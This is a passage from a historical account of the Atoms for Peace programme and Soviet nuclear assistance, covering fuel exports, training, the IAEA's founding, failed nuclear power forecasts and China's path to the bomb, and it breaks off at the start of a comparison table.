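At first, the United States did not intend to export fuel that anyone could use directly in a bomb. The National Security Council had specified that the material for foreign research reactors should not be "of weapons quality", according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Research Reactors for Foreign Application*. The early agreements therefore limited enrichment to 20%.

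They also limited the amount. According to Krige, the limit was usually 6 kilograms of 20%-enriched uranium at a time. This probably applied only to the uranium-235, because Brazil received 5.7 kilograms of uranium-235 at that enrichment for its São Paulo reactor in December 1958. Six kilograms of uranium-235 is less than a tenth of what the IAEA now counts as a significant quantity in uranium enriched to less than 20%.

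The Commission relaxed the enrichment limit in 1958. More highly enriched fuel fits more uranium-235 into a core of the same size, so researchers can get a more intense supply of neutrons. Under the new policy, a friendly country whose agreement included comprehensive safeguards could receive highly enriched fuel for research reactors, with up to 8 kilograms of uranium-235 per core loading, and for materials-testing reactors. In June, American officials were negotiating an amendment to let Denmark have 90% enriched fuel, which they expected to be the first use of the policy. The fuel arrived within six months.

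The table adds up the uranium shipments listed in the 1959 progress report, from mid-September 1958 to the end of June 1959. It leaves out trace amounts for instruments and a 10-gram sample sent to France.

| Enrichment | Uranium-235 shipped | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3.5% | 73.7 kg | France, Norway |
| About 20% | 40.5 kg | Belgium, Brazil, France, Italy, Switzerland, West Germany |
| 90% | 25.2 kg | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark |

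The 90% enriched shipments contained about one significant quantity of uranium-235 in total, divided among four countries. Canada received the most, 10.9 kilograms. A limit on each core kept individual shipments small, but the total could grow as countries built more reactors and refuelled them.

By June 1959, the United States had sent abroad only 286 kilograms of uranium-235 at all enrichments. It eventually distributed more than 25 tons of highly enriched uranium to 30 recipients, according to Jessica Varnum's 2013 article in Nuclear Engineering International. Nearly all of this must therefore have left the country after mid-1959. Some of it stayed abroad for decades. An American cable from 2005, published in Scoop's *Cablegate*, reported that Turkey was willing to exchange the highly enriched fuel it still had at its reactor near Istanbul.

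### Schools and libraries

Training began before most of the agreements existed. In March 1955 the Commission opened a reactor school at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. The first course had room for about 20 foreign students and was to last around seven months, with lectures, laboratory work and practice on reactors. Tuition was about $500. The State Department asked 24 of its posts abroad to seek two nominations each. The planners thought the school would be most useful to South American, Mediterranean and Asian countries. By February 1957 the school had 162 graduates, 116 of them from 34 foreign countries.

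The Oak Ridge Institute of Nuclear Studies, in Tennessee, taught a shorter course on radioisotopes, the radioactive forms of elements that doctors and biologists use as tracers. It lasted four weeks and required the equivalent of a bachelor's degree and knowledge of English. Oak Ridge planned a special session for up to 32 foreign students in May 1955 and then reserved about five places for foreign students in each regular course. Other trainees joined research groups at American laboratories for 6 to 18 months or took a nine-month course in industrial hygiene. The Commission also arranged one or two years of preliminary science education for promising students from countries with few trained people.

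By June 1959, 1,021 foreigners had taken the Commission's formal courses, and since 1956 it had helped arrange individual programmes for more than 800. A centre in Puerto Rico taught in Spanish to attract Latin Americans, but only 42 of the 182 people it had enrolled came from Latin American countries, and only two students completed its full-length course in 1958–59.

The formal courses covered subjects such as uranium mining, reactor operation and radiochemistry, but none was specifically about reprocessing. The individual programmes are harder to judge because the progress report does not list what people studied.

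The Commission also gave other countries technical libraries. Each contained about 10,000 of the Commission's research reports, 28 bound volumes of its National Nuclear Energy Series, abstracts of some 50,000 reports and articles, and 25,000 sets of index cards. Japan, Belgium, Britain and Canada were among the first recipients, and the number of recipient countries later reached 45. The libraries matched those open to readers at 42 places in the United States, and the Commission kept them up to date. In exchange, it asked each country for its unclassified papers.

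### Declassification and the Geneva conference

A large declassification effort provided more material for the courses and libraries. By February 1956, the Commission had reviewed 25,000 technical reports, mainly for the benefit of American companies. It released about a third of them completely and moved another quarter into a new category that engineers in industry could read with a limited security clearance. The rest, roughly two-fifths, presumably kept their previous restrictions.

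The United States made its largest release of information to foreigners at the International Conference on the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy, which opened in Geneva on 8 August 1955. In December 1953, Strauss had suggested a scientific conference for its propaganda value. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired the Commission's scientific advisory committee, helped make it a real exchange of research rather than an openly political event. More than 1,400 delegates from 73 countries came, and Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, presided.

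The Americans contributed over 550 of the published papers and gave full engineering details of civilian nuclear plants that were running or under construction. They also flew in a working pool reactor from Oak Ridge and set it up in a wooden chalet in the grounds of the Palais des Nations, where some 50,000 people saw it. Technically qualified visitors could operate it, which was meant to show that any country could run a reactor safely. Switzerland bought it afterwards for $180,000. About 50 British companies and 16 American ones looked for customers at a trade fair in Geneva.

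American chemists at the conference also described using an organic solvent to separate the uranium and plutonium in used fuel from the radioactive by-products, in addition to the French disclosures on plutonium extraction. The United States later went beyond publishing papers on reprocessing, and by 1959 it was giving "substantial technical advice" on the design of Eurochemic, a joint European reprocessing plant at Mol in Belgium.

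Krige argues that this openness also served intelligence gathering. In 1950 a panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner, with Rabi as a member, had written a report for the State Department. A secret appendix advised the department to learn about foreign science through American scientists. The scientists were to talk freely with colleagues at conferences, without arousing suspicion.

At Geneva, American scientists learned how capable their Soviet counterparts were. Vladimir Veksler described a particle accelerator that would be the most powerful in the world, and the American physicist Fred Seitz cited it the following spring when he appealed for military funding of high-energy physics. A congressman who had attended with the Joint Committee warned that the United States was training too few scientists and engineers.

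Krige also sees the exports as a means of surveillance. When the Commission began sending radioisotopes abroad in 1947, it required recipients to report on their progress every six months and to open their laboratories to qualified scientists of any nationality. Reactors that used enriched uranium extended this oversight, because their owners depended on a supplier for fuel and had to accept inspection. Britain, France and Canada, by contrast, were marketing power reactors that ran on natural uranium.

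The Berkner appendix shows that officials had considered using conferences to gather intelligence, and the reactions to Geneva show that Americans learned a great deal there. It is less clear that intelligence was a reason for holding the conference. Krige infers from Rabi's place on the panel that Rabi must have known of the possibility, but cites no plan for Geneva itself. The point about fuel is stronger because the agreements openly provided for inspection.

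### Why the IAEA did not become a fuel bank

All of these exports went directly from the United States to the recipient, not through the international pool Eisenhower had proposed. The State Department's March 1954 outline still gave the new agency the job of receiving, storing and allocating material.

The agency's role began to shrink that summer, when Washington started planning it without the Soviet Union. A revised American outline treated the agency more as a broker between suppliers and recipients, and the British draft that followed made it mainly a clearing house for information. In March 1955, the negotiating countries had a text that allowed for both a clearing house and a store of material. According to the State Department's internal history, the text provided for some inspection but did not list it among the agency's functions.

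The Soviet government announced in July 1955 that it would join the talks and contribute 50 kilograms of fissile material. It wanted suppliers to deliver directly to recipients, with the agency sponsoring the agreements. By October it instead favoured an agency that held material and had its own inspectors. The State Department thought that a late August meeting of experts in Geneva on how to detect diversion might have persuaded the Soviets. Later that year, American officials also decided that the statute needed stronger and more explicit controls.

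Twelve countries, including the Soviet Union and India, agreed on a revised text in Washington in the spring of 1956. The American delegate, James Wadsworth (1956), described the result to Dulles in *Report of the Chairman United States Delegation to the Working Level Meeting*. The agency could still run a pool, but only if the nuclear powers later agreed among themselves to fill it. No supplier had to provide any material. A country's only obligation on joining was to pay a small share of the administrative budget.

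The agency became responsible for safeguards. Any country that wanted its help would have to account for nuclear material, admit inspectors and accept controls on reprocessing and the resulting plutonium. India objected to several of these provisions. The draft let the agency require countries to deposit surplus plutonium, but India wanted them to keep it on their own territory, subject only to accounting.

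The Indian delegate also challenged the United States to say how much fissile material it would give. Wadsworth refused, partly to keep some bargaining power while India held out on safeguards. The United States had announced in late 1954 that it was setting aside 100 kilograms for the agency. The Operations Coordinating Board's *Progress Report on Nuclear Energy Projects and Related Information Programs* (1954) describes this as useful evidence of American good faith. In 1956 Eisenhower offered about 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235.

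The IAEA's statute took effect in July 1957, but the agency could not draw on the American offer until it signed an agreement with the United States in May 1959. The Soviet Union and Britain signed agreements the same day for 50 and 20 kilograms respectively. The three countries promised to supply material for approved projects but did not give the agency a stockpile.

By then there was little demand for a bank. Most interested countries already had an agreement with the United States, and the first two dozen agreements predated the IAEA by two years. Natural uranium was in surplus worldwide. Suppliers also had political reasons to deal directly with recipients, and in 1960 American officials still expected to do so where they had large joint programmes or "political considerations" favoured it.

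The IAEA arranged some transfers. Its first project involving reactor fuel supplied a Japanese research reactor with three tons of natural uranium donated by Canada. Finland and Yugoslavia, which had no bilateral agreement with the United States, obtained American research reactors and fuel through the agency. To give the agency more such work, the United States let its bilateral agreements with Chile, Colombia, Lebanon and Pakistan expire and extended six others for only two years.

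Inspection began slowly. The IAEA's board first formally considered a safeguards system in June 1959, when India's governor led the opposition. The board provisionally approved one in April 1960, and that September the member states backed it by more than two to one over the objections of India and the Soviet bloc. The United States offered four of its own reactors for practice inspections, to show that inspection did not violate a country's sovereignty. Eight countries said they were willing to discuss having the IAEA take over inspections under their American agreements. At first, the new rules covered only reactors of up to 100 megawatts, which left out large power reactors and reprocessing plants.

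## The promise of cheap nuclear energy and what recipients got

In his UN speech *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) offered the world electricity as well as research. He gave the proposed agency the "special purpose" of supplying abundant electricity to "the power-starved areas of the world". Nuclear power was "no dream of the future", he said, because the capability already existed.

That was true in a narrow sense, because an experimental reactor in Idaho had generated what Buck (1983), in *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*, calls a token amount of electricity in December 1951. But none of the Commission's reactor projects at the time of the speech was likely to produce significant civilian power within the decade, according to Holl, Anders and Buck (1986), in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*. Even Shippingport, the full-size demonstration plant, had no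 chance of producing electricity at a competitive price. Goodman and Krymm, in *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, count only two power reactors worldwide in 1955, with a combined capacity of 7.4 megawatts.

Eisenhower heard such doubts in private at the National Security Council meeting of February 1955. Cutler and Wilson raised the cost of nuclear power, and Admiral Radford added that people generally thought American reactor development was further along than it was. Strauss disagreed. Eisenhower replied that technicians had checked every line of his speeches to avoid false optimism, but that the goal was worth "sticking out your neck a bit". He had heard that people in Paris were paying $62 a ton for coal, and thought this meant nuclear power might already be economical in some places.

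Supporters of the programme also hoped that reactors would power ships and produce fresh water. The United States launched a nuclear merchant ship, the *Savannah*, in 1959. It carried passengers and cargo in the 1960s but never covered its costs. In 1967 Eisenhower and Strauss, both out of office by then, proposed large reactors to desalinate seawater for Israel and its Arab neighbours, but nobody built them.

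### "Too cheap to meter"

Strauss made the most famous promise in a September 1954 speech to science writers. He expected the next generation to have "electrical energy too cheap to meter" in their homes. He also predicted an end to great regional famines, fast and safe travel over and under the sea, and much longer lives.

The phrase "too cheap to meter" made some economic sense. Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* reports that early studies suggested fuel would account for almost none of the cost of nuclear electricity. If a utility's costs hardly depend on how much electricity its customers use, it can charge a flat fee and do without meters. Strauss compared electricity with water when reporters asked about the prediction a few days later.

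A flat fee could still be high, because customers would have to pay for the power station and the wires. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating, an Ohio utility, called the phrase "a myth" because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a "delusion".

Some defenders of nuclear power have since argued that Strauss meant fusion, the joining of light nuclei, on which the Commission had a secret research programme. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, made this case in 1980, citing Strauss's son and former Commission staff. Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, reports in the agency's *Too Cheap to Meter* that he found no evidence for this claim in Strauss's papers. His staff's suggestions for the speech concerned current work on fission. When the reporters asked about commercial power from "atomic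 piles", an early name for fission reactors, Strauss repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". He was much more cautious about fusion, which he described in August 1955 as a very long-range prospect.

Wellock concludes that Strauss meant fission but was giving a personal opinion. Strauss had told the science writers that a serious government body should not make predictions, though he felt free to make some himself.

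### Forecasts and outcomes

The Commission once expected the United States to have 2 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1960 (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of one large modern reactor). Time magazine later reported that the Commission admitted the country would be lucky to have 0.75 gigawatts.

In 1962 the Commission forecast 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity for 1980. Utilities then began ordering reactors much faster than it had expected, and forecasters raised their estimates. Goodman and Krymm list forecasts for 1980 of 95 gigawatts made in 1966, 151 in 1971 and 102 in 1974. The United States had about 52 gigawatts in 1980, which was closest to the 1962 forecast.

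The forecasts for 2000 were much further off. Gielecki and Hewlett give the Commission's 1972 forecast. A report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory gives the 1975 revision by the Energy Research and Development Administration, which had taken over the Commission's research. The 1979 figure comes from the GAO, Congress's audit agency, which based it on existing orders and official expectations from before the Three Mile Island accident that March.

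| Forecast of nuclear capacity in 2000 | United States (gigawatts) | World (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1972 | 825 to 1,500 | |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1974 | 850 to 1,400 | 2,450 to 3,950 |
| Goodman and Krymm, 1975, main estimate | | 3,600 |
| Energy Research and Development Administration, 1975, low case | 625 | |
| GAO, 1979 | 340 | |
| Actual capacity in 2000 | About 98 | About 350 |

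American capacity reached less than an eighth of the Commission's lowest forecast from the early 1970s, and world capacity reached about a tenth of Goodman and Krymm's main estimate.

Goodman and Krymm had a reasonable argument that nuclear stations would save money on fuel. After the price of oil quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, they estimated that fuel cost at most 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour in a nuclear station and 1.6 cents in an oil-fired one. A station running at 65% of capacity produces about 5,700 kilowatt-hours a year per kilowatt of capacity, so nuclear fuel would save about $70 a year per kilowatt. That would repay the extra cost of building a nuclear station within three or four years.

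The extra cost turned out to be much larger. Gielecki and Hewlett report on 75 American plants whose construction began between 1966 and 1977. For those started in 1966–67, utilities first estimated an average of $298 per kilowatt and paid $623, in 1982 dollars and excluding interest. For those started in 1974–75, they first estimated $615 and paid $2,346. Even after adjusting for inflation, that overrun would have used up more than ten years of the fuel savings Goodman and Krymm expected.

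Inexperience was one reason reactors cost more than expected. In the mid-1960s manufacturers had sold several plants at fixed prices and absorbed large unexpected costs, so the first buyers did not see what a reactor really cost. By 1967 utilities were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, when the largest one running produced 255. Bigger plants cost less per kilowatt in principle, but they took so much longer to build that the savings disappeared. Most were also custom-built, so builders had little chance to learn from repetition.

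Delays were especially expensive when interest rates were high. If a utility spreads its spending evenly over the construction period, interest adds about 20% to the cost at a 6% rate over six years, and about 86% at 12% over ten years. Goodman and Krymm noted in 1975 that nuclear programmes needed large amounts of capital just as inflation and interest rates were peaking.

Meanwhile, the need for new power stations shrank. Before the oil crisis, planners expected electricity use in industrial countries to keep growing by 7 or 8% a year, which would have multiplied it about six or seven times between 1974 and 2000. American demand grew by 2.9% a year from 1974 to 1993. At that rate, it would only double between 1974 and 2000. Slower demand could explain a shortfall in capacity of roughly a factor of three. The rest of the shortfall must have other causes, such as utilities choosing coal or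 gas.

Regulation added to the costs. The 1971 Calvert Cliffs court decision required the Commission to consider all the environmental effects of a plant before licensing it, which contributed to a long backlog. A serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to stricter safety rules and expensive alterations. The average nuclear plant's staff grew from 150 in 1977 to more than 1,000 in 1990.

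The decline began before the accidents. Utilities never finished any of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and the official outlook for 2000 had fallen by more than half before Three Mile Island. The GAO calculated that capacity would reach 152 gigawatts if utilities finished every plant that already had a construction permit and the government issued no more. Capacity peaked at about 100 gigawatts because utilities abandoned many of those plants.

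Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has also fallen. In 1980 the IAEA still published an estimate that it would be 26 to 35% in 2000. The actual share peaked at about 17% in the 1990s and had dropped to about 9% by 2024.

### Electricity in poorer countries

Goodman and Krymm expected nuclear capacity in developing countries outside the communist bloc to grow from 2 gigawatts in 1975 to 360 in 2000. Actual capacity in 2000 was less than 30 gigawatts, about two-thirds of it in South Korea and Taiwan. In 2024, eight low- or middle-income countries outside Europe and the former Soviet Union ran power reactors: Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Iran, Mexico, Pakistan and South Africa. Bangladesh, Egypt and Turkey were building their first.

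Poorer countries faced the same costs as the United States and had to pay much of the bill in foreign currency. Goodman and Krymm observed that shortages of foreign exchange were forcing many of them to put off even highly profitable projects. Most developing countries also had grids far too small for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. A grid has to keep working when its largest generating unit fails, so engineers generally avoid building one that supplies more than about a tenth of the total. A 1,000-megawatt reactor therefore needs a grid of about 10,000 megawatts.

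American officials recognized the problem early. In 1955 the National Security Council wanted more work on small reactors, which might sell better abroad, and the Commission asked companies for proposals that September. But the reactors that American utilities bought in the 1960s kept getting bigger.

South Korea did get the nuclear power Eisenhower had described. It was one of the world's poorer countries when it signed an agreement with the United States in 1956. It started a small American research reactor in 1962, opened its first nuclear power station in 1978 and won a contract in 2009 to build four reactors in the United Arab Emirates. The Philippines also signed an early agreement and finished a large American reactor at Bataan in the 1980s, but never ran it.

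### Medicine, farming and trained scientists

Radioisotopes brought benefits to many more countries. They serve as tracers and can treat cancer. Varnum, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that about 10,000 hospitals worldwide use medical isotopes and that doctors in the United States and Europe perform 28 million procedures with them every year. These figures show that the technology is useful, but they give less information about how much of the benefit reached poorer recipients.

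Farmers gained new crop varieties. Plant breeders expose seeds to radiation to cause random mutations, then grow the seeds and select plants with useful traits, such as shorter stems or disease resistance. They have registered more than 3,000 varieties developed through induced mutations, mostly with radiation. That count does not measure how much more food these varieties produced than conventional breeding would have.

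The evidence for pest control is clearer. Technicians breed large numbers of male insects, sterilize them with gamma rays and release them. Wild females that mate with them produce no offspring, so the population shrinks with each generation. In the 1990s this method helped eliminate the tsetse fly, which spreads sleeping sickness and a similar cattle disease, from the main island of Zanzibar.

Recipients did not need their own reactor for most of these benefits. The United States had been exporting isotopes since 1947, six years before Eisenhower's speech. The gamma-ray sources used on seeds and insects last for years and are easy to ship. Technetium-99m, the most common isotope in medical scans, loses half its radioactivity in six hours, but producers fly hospitals the longer-lived isotope that decays into it. A local reactor could supply other short-lived isotopes and was valuable for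 training and physics, but a country could get much of the medical and agricultural benefit without receiving any fissile material.

The value of training scientists is harder to judge. Those scientists staffed universities, hospitals and research centres, and South Korea could hardly have built a nuclear industry without them. Distillations' *Atoms for Peace* (2014) notes that the programme also trained scientists for the Indian and Pakistani nuclear programmes, both of which later produced weapons.

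### Hamblin's critique

The historian Jacob Hamblin gives a much harsher account in *The Wretched Atom* (2021). He argues that American governments promised power, food and water to gain influence over countries that had recently been colonies or under occupation. In return, the United States sought uranium and thorium, leverage over other countries' weapons programmes and, later, secure supplies of oil.

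Official historians support part of this argument. Holl and colleagues, writing for the Department of Energy, say the Commission somewhat preferred agreements with individual countries to working through an international agency, because the agreements gave the United States more economic and political leverage. They also quote an official who told Nelson Rockefeller, one of Eisenhower's advisers, that the programme would provide an "Atomic Marshall Plan", a reference to the American aid that had helped rebuild Western Europe.

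The Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo provided almost two-thirds of the uranium that the US military acquired in the 1950s, according to *'Atoms for Peace' Was Never All That Peaceful* (Song, 2023). In 1959 the colony received Africa's first reactor under Atoms for Peace. When the Congo became independent a year later and civil war broke out, the Commission told a CIA agent to steal the reactor's fuel rods, but the plan was later dropped.

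Song also blames the programme for helping to hide the harm done to uranium miners in the Congo and on Navajo land in the American Southwest. Much of that uranium went into weapons, so the United States would have wanted it even without exporting reactors.

Hamblin's argument explains the suppliers' motives better than it explains what recipients got. A government that wanted influence could still provide isotopes that helped patients, and recipients had aims of their own. The critique also leaves suppliers with a difficult choice, because the leased fuel and inspection rights that gave the United States influence over other countries were also its main means of keeping its exports out of weapons.

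## Soviet nuclear assistance to China, Eastern Europe and client states

The Soviet Union announced its own nuclear sharing programme on 17 January 1955, less than five months after Eisenhower signed the Atomic Energy Act. It offered research reactors, particle accelerators and training to China, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and East Germany, and in April it added Hungary and Bulgaria. By the end of May, shortly before the first American agreement took effect, it had signed agreements with all the main countries of its bloc.

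*The Soviet Union and the Atom* (Jonas 1958), a study for the US Air Force, attributes the Soviet offer of nuclear assistance partly to competition with the new American programme. The Soviet Union's allies had also been sending it uranium since the war and wanted something in return, and Soviet physicists were eager to talk to foreign colleagues.

In June 1954 the Soviet government started a 5-megawatt nuclear power station, at a time when no Western country was running a reactor designed to produce electricity. It advertised the station by showing models at trade fairs around the world. In July 1955, a month before the Geneva conference, the Soviet Academy of Sciences held its own conference in Moscow on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. It invited scientists from 41 countries at about two weeks' notice.

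### Reactors for the allies and an institute at Dubna

The 2-megawatt reactors for Eastern Europe used enriched uranium and ordinary water, so they could make very little plutonium. China got a 6.5-megawatt heavy-water reactor, whose power its operators could raise to 10 megawatts. Soviet scientists showed a reactor of this type to only one visiting delegation, the Chinese.

Recipients got technical documents free but paid for the equipment. Poland complained about the price and eventually paid about $1 million for its reactor. The Soviet Union delivered the reactors late. It had promised them for 1955 and 1956, but Czechoslovakia's started in September 1957, East Germany's that December, and Poland's and China's in mid-1958.

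Some of the training took place at the Joint Institute of Nuclear Research, which the Soviet Union and ten allies founded in March 1956 in Dubna, about 80 miles from Moscow. The Soviet Union contributed two existing laboratories and 47.25% of the budget. China paid 20%, East Germany and Poland 6.75% each, and North Korea 0.05%.

Jonas considered the Dubna institute a poor bargain for the allies. They paid more than half the running costs, but in September 1956 they supplied at most 50 of the 1,300 staff, and Soviet scientists ran every laboratory. The institute specialized in high-energy physics, which was of little use to countries that wanted power stations. It was more useful to China, whose leading physicist Wang Ganchang worked there from 1956 to 1960, became its deputy director and then helped develop the Chinese bomb.

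### China's path from a research reactor to a bomb

China had wanted nuclear weapons from the start. In *Between Aid and Restriction*, Shen and Xia (2012) reconstruct the negotiations from Chinese and Russian documents and interviews with participants. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev visited China in October 1954, Mao Zedong said he was interested in nuclear weapons and hoped for Soviet help. Khrushchev, surprised by the request, replied that Soviet weapons already protected China and that it needed its money for economic development. He offered a small research reactor instead.

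On 15 January 1955, two days before the Soviet announcement, Chinese leaders approved a secret nuclear weapons programme. On 20 January the two governments agreed to prospect for uranium together, with the Soviet Union buying whatever China did not need. An agreement of 27 April covered the reactor, its fuel, a cyclotron and training, and another in August 1956 covered nuclear facilities and laboratories. Chinese officials repeatedly said that their main purpose was to learn how to produce material for a bomb. Soviet officials declined to respond, and the documents they provided never discussed weapons.

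Soviet policy on helping China with bombs and missiles changed in the summer of 1957. In June the chief Soviet adviser in Beijing answered a Chinese request for such help by saying that he needed instructions. Also in June, Khrushchev defeated an attempt by senior colleagues to remove him, and in July he sent an envoy to ask for Mao's support, which Mao gave. On 22 July the adviser told the Chinese that his government was willing to help.

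In a defence agreement signed on 15 October 1957, the Soviet Union promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment to enrich uranium, sample missiles and help designing a test site. A further agreement in September 1958 set completion dates of 1959 or 1960 for the industrial projects.

Shen and Xia believe that Khrushchev was repaying Mao for his support, though they cite no document in which Khrushchev says so. An older account by the historian Victor Gobarev emphasizes Khrushchev's belief in world revolution and China's importance as an ally, but this does not explain as well why the Soviet answer changed within weeks. China also publicly backed Soviet disarmament proposals until the late 1950s while pursuing its own bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*.

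The Soviet Union limited even its military help. Soviet weapon designers who went to China in 1958 could lecture only on their own part of a 1951 bomb design, and their superiors refused to share a newer one. A missile expert had orders to discuss only equipment that China had already received.

In August 1958 China began shelling Jinmen, an island held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev feared that Mao would draw him into a war with the United States. China then took months to hand over an unexploded American Sidewinder missile that Soviet engineers wanted to study, and it arrived without its heat-seeking sensor.

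The model bomb had meanwhile been waiting in sealed railway wagons. Soviet officials asked China to build a special storeroom for it, then objected to the storeroom's security. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet party leadership wrote that it was suspending delivery because news of the transfer could wreck the Geneva talks on banning nuclear tests. It proposed to reconsider in two years, and argued that China would not need the design until it had fissile material.

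Khrushchev probably meant this as a warning, since he continued to provide other military technology. But relations worsened, and by 23 August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home, taking important blueprints with them. The Chinese named their bomb project 596, after the date of the Soviet letter, June 1959, and tested the bomb on 16 October 1964.

### What the civilian and military help contributed

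The fissile material for the first Chinese bomb was highly enriched uranium from a gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou, for which the Soviet Union had supplied equipment under the defence agreement. In gaseous diffusion, pumps force uranium hexafluoride gas through a porous barrier, and molecules containing uranium-235 pass through slightly more readily because they are lighter. Each stage raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43%, so enriching natural uranium to 90% uranium-235 takes more than 1,600 stages.

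Five Soviet specialists were still installing equipment at Lanzhou when Moscow recalled them in July 1960. The Chinese historians Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng, whom Shen and Xia quote, conclude that the Soviet Union had shared advanced reactor technology but not advanced diffusion technology, including the barrier.

The civilian reactor would have taken much longer to produce enough plutonium for a bomb. A 7-megawatt reactor running on natural uranium would have needed about four years to make 8 kilograms, and this one used slightly enriched fuel, which yields less plutonium. The reactor was mainly useful for training. Soviet specialists taught Chinese scientists to run it, study enriched uranium and extract small amounts of plutonium. Shen and Xia report that the number of nuclear physicists at the host institute rose from about 60 to 6,000 between May 1957 and November 1959, though the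 larger figure probably includes other staff.

The time Soviet aid saved China is harder to estimate. The Soviet Union had promised to help with 30 industrial projects, of which nine were complete by September 1960. Another nine shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. Shen and Xia nevertheless conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six nuclear agreements of the 1950s, and that the Soviet withdrawal slowed the programme but did not stop it.

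*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects Soviet claims to have saved China at least 15 years and argues that foreign help hindered China in the longer term. The evidence of broken promises supports the first point better than the second. A half-equipped enrichment plant and several years of training still gave a country with few nuclear physicists a considerable start. Both governments had reasons to distort the record. Chinese accounts emphasize self-reliance, while Khrushchev told Japanese visitors shortly before the test that he had kept no secrets from China.

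### Eastern Europe's dependence on Soviet fuel

The Soviet Union gave its European allies no comparable help with weapons. It received uranium from mines in East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Hungary, and began paying for it more regularly after the Hungarian revolt of 1956. None of these countries had an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Jonas predicted that Moscow would oppose such plants for as long as it could, to prevent another nuclear-armed state, the "fourth country" problem, from emerging in its bloc.

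The Soviet Union's allies in Eastern Europe wanted power stations, which produce far more plutonium than small research reactors. East Germany hoped to have 20 by 1970. The Soviet Union agreed in July 1956 to help with the first, which was due in 1960 but took until 1966. Czechoslovakia chose a 150-megawatt design that used heavy water and the country's own natural uranium, so it did not depend on Soviet enrichment. Czechoslovakia also planned to finish its plant in 1960 but took until 1972.

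The power reactors the Soviet Union later exported to its allies used ordinary water and enriched fuel, although many of its own used graphite. The Soviet Union supplied the fuel and took it back after use for reprocessing. This removed a great deal of potential bomb material, since a 1,000-megawatt reactor of this type leaves roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium in its used fuel each year, or about 25 significant quantities. The arrangement lasted until the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1992 a Russian law banned imports of nuclear waste.

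Refusing to supply a reactor could weaken Soviet control. Romania, which was already pursuing an independent foreign policy, asked Moscow for a nuclear power station in 1965. Szalontai and Radchenko report in *North Korea's Efforts to Acquire Nuclear Technology and Nuclear Weapons* that Moscow did not agree, and Romania turned to Britain, the United States and Canada.

### North Korea, Egypt and Libya

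North Korea joined the Dubna institute in 1956 and in September 1959 signed an agreement with the Soviet Union for a research centre. Szalontai and Radchenko see this partly as a response to South Korea's agreement with the United States. Construction at Yongbyon began in 1962–63, and the 2-megawatt reactor started in 1965, three years after South Korea's.

North Korea then asked for a power station. The Soviet Union and its European allies refused or evaded its requests in 1967, and Soviet officials suspected that Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, wanted weapons. Kathryn Weathersby of the Wilson Center told VOA that documents from the 1970s and early 1980s also show that North Korea kept asking for nuclear technology and the Soviets tried to avoid its requests.

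In *The Peaceful Origins of North Korea's Nuclear Programme in the Cold War*, Woo (2022) disputes that the programme aimed at a bomb from the beginning. Woo studied North Korean publications and Soviet records up to 1965 and found an interest in industrial uses, especially isotopes, but no direct evidence that Kim was actively pursuing weapons. A secret military aim is still possible, because North Korean archives remain closed. The later requests for a power station do not settle the question, because such a station could have served both civilian and military purposes.

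The Soviet Union gradually attached stricter conditions to its assistance. North Korea accepted IAEA inspections of the Yongbyon research reactor in 1977 and joined the NPT in 1985, a condition Moscow had set for supplying a nuclear power station. The Soviet Union collapsed before it could build the station. The plutonium for North Korea's bombs came from a graphite-moderated, natural-uranium reactor that the country built itself.

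Egypt signed a nuclear agreement with the Soviet Union in 1957 and began operating a 2-megawatt Soviet reactor in 1961. It did not ratify the NPT until 1981. Libya ratified in 1975, the year Soviet aid began, and received a 10-megawatt research reactor in the early 1980s. The aid continued until 1986, according to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of a book by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann. Both reactors were too small to make a significant quantity of plutonium in a year. Libya later bought enrichment equipment through a Pakistani smuggling network, but gave up its weapons programme in 2003.

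### Why Soviet terms tightened

China had shown that an ally could take Soviet help and then ignore Soviet wishes. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, later called the decision to withhold the model bomb a "blunder", because it came too late to stop the Chinese programme and left Moscow without leverage. A supplier that controlled a reactor's fuel could keep some leverage as long as the reactor ran.

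The Soviet Union tightened secrecy even before the specialists came home. In December 1959 the KGB, the Soviet security service, received a report complaining that Chinese scientists had questioned a Soviet visitor about classified subjects. The party leadership responded in March 1960 with stricter rules for scientists working abroad.

Moscow had reasons besides the break with China to limit its nuclear assistance. Jonas had already described Soviet efforts to limit the East European programmes in 1958, when the defence agreement with China was still in force. During the 1960s Moscow also wanted a treaty that would keep West Germany from getting the bomb, and it could hardly demand one while spreading weapon technology itself.

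The tightening did not cover everything. Aleksey Lebedev writes in *Return to the Russian Federation of Irradiated Fuel Assemblies* that the Soviet Union built many research reactors abroad in the 1960s and 1970s, mainly for political reasons, and supplied them with highly enriched uranium. Its other research reactor customers included Iraq and Yugoslavia.

### Soviet and American practice compared

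| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for early research reactors | Grants of $350,000 towards the cost | Recipients paid the manufacturing cost |
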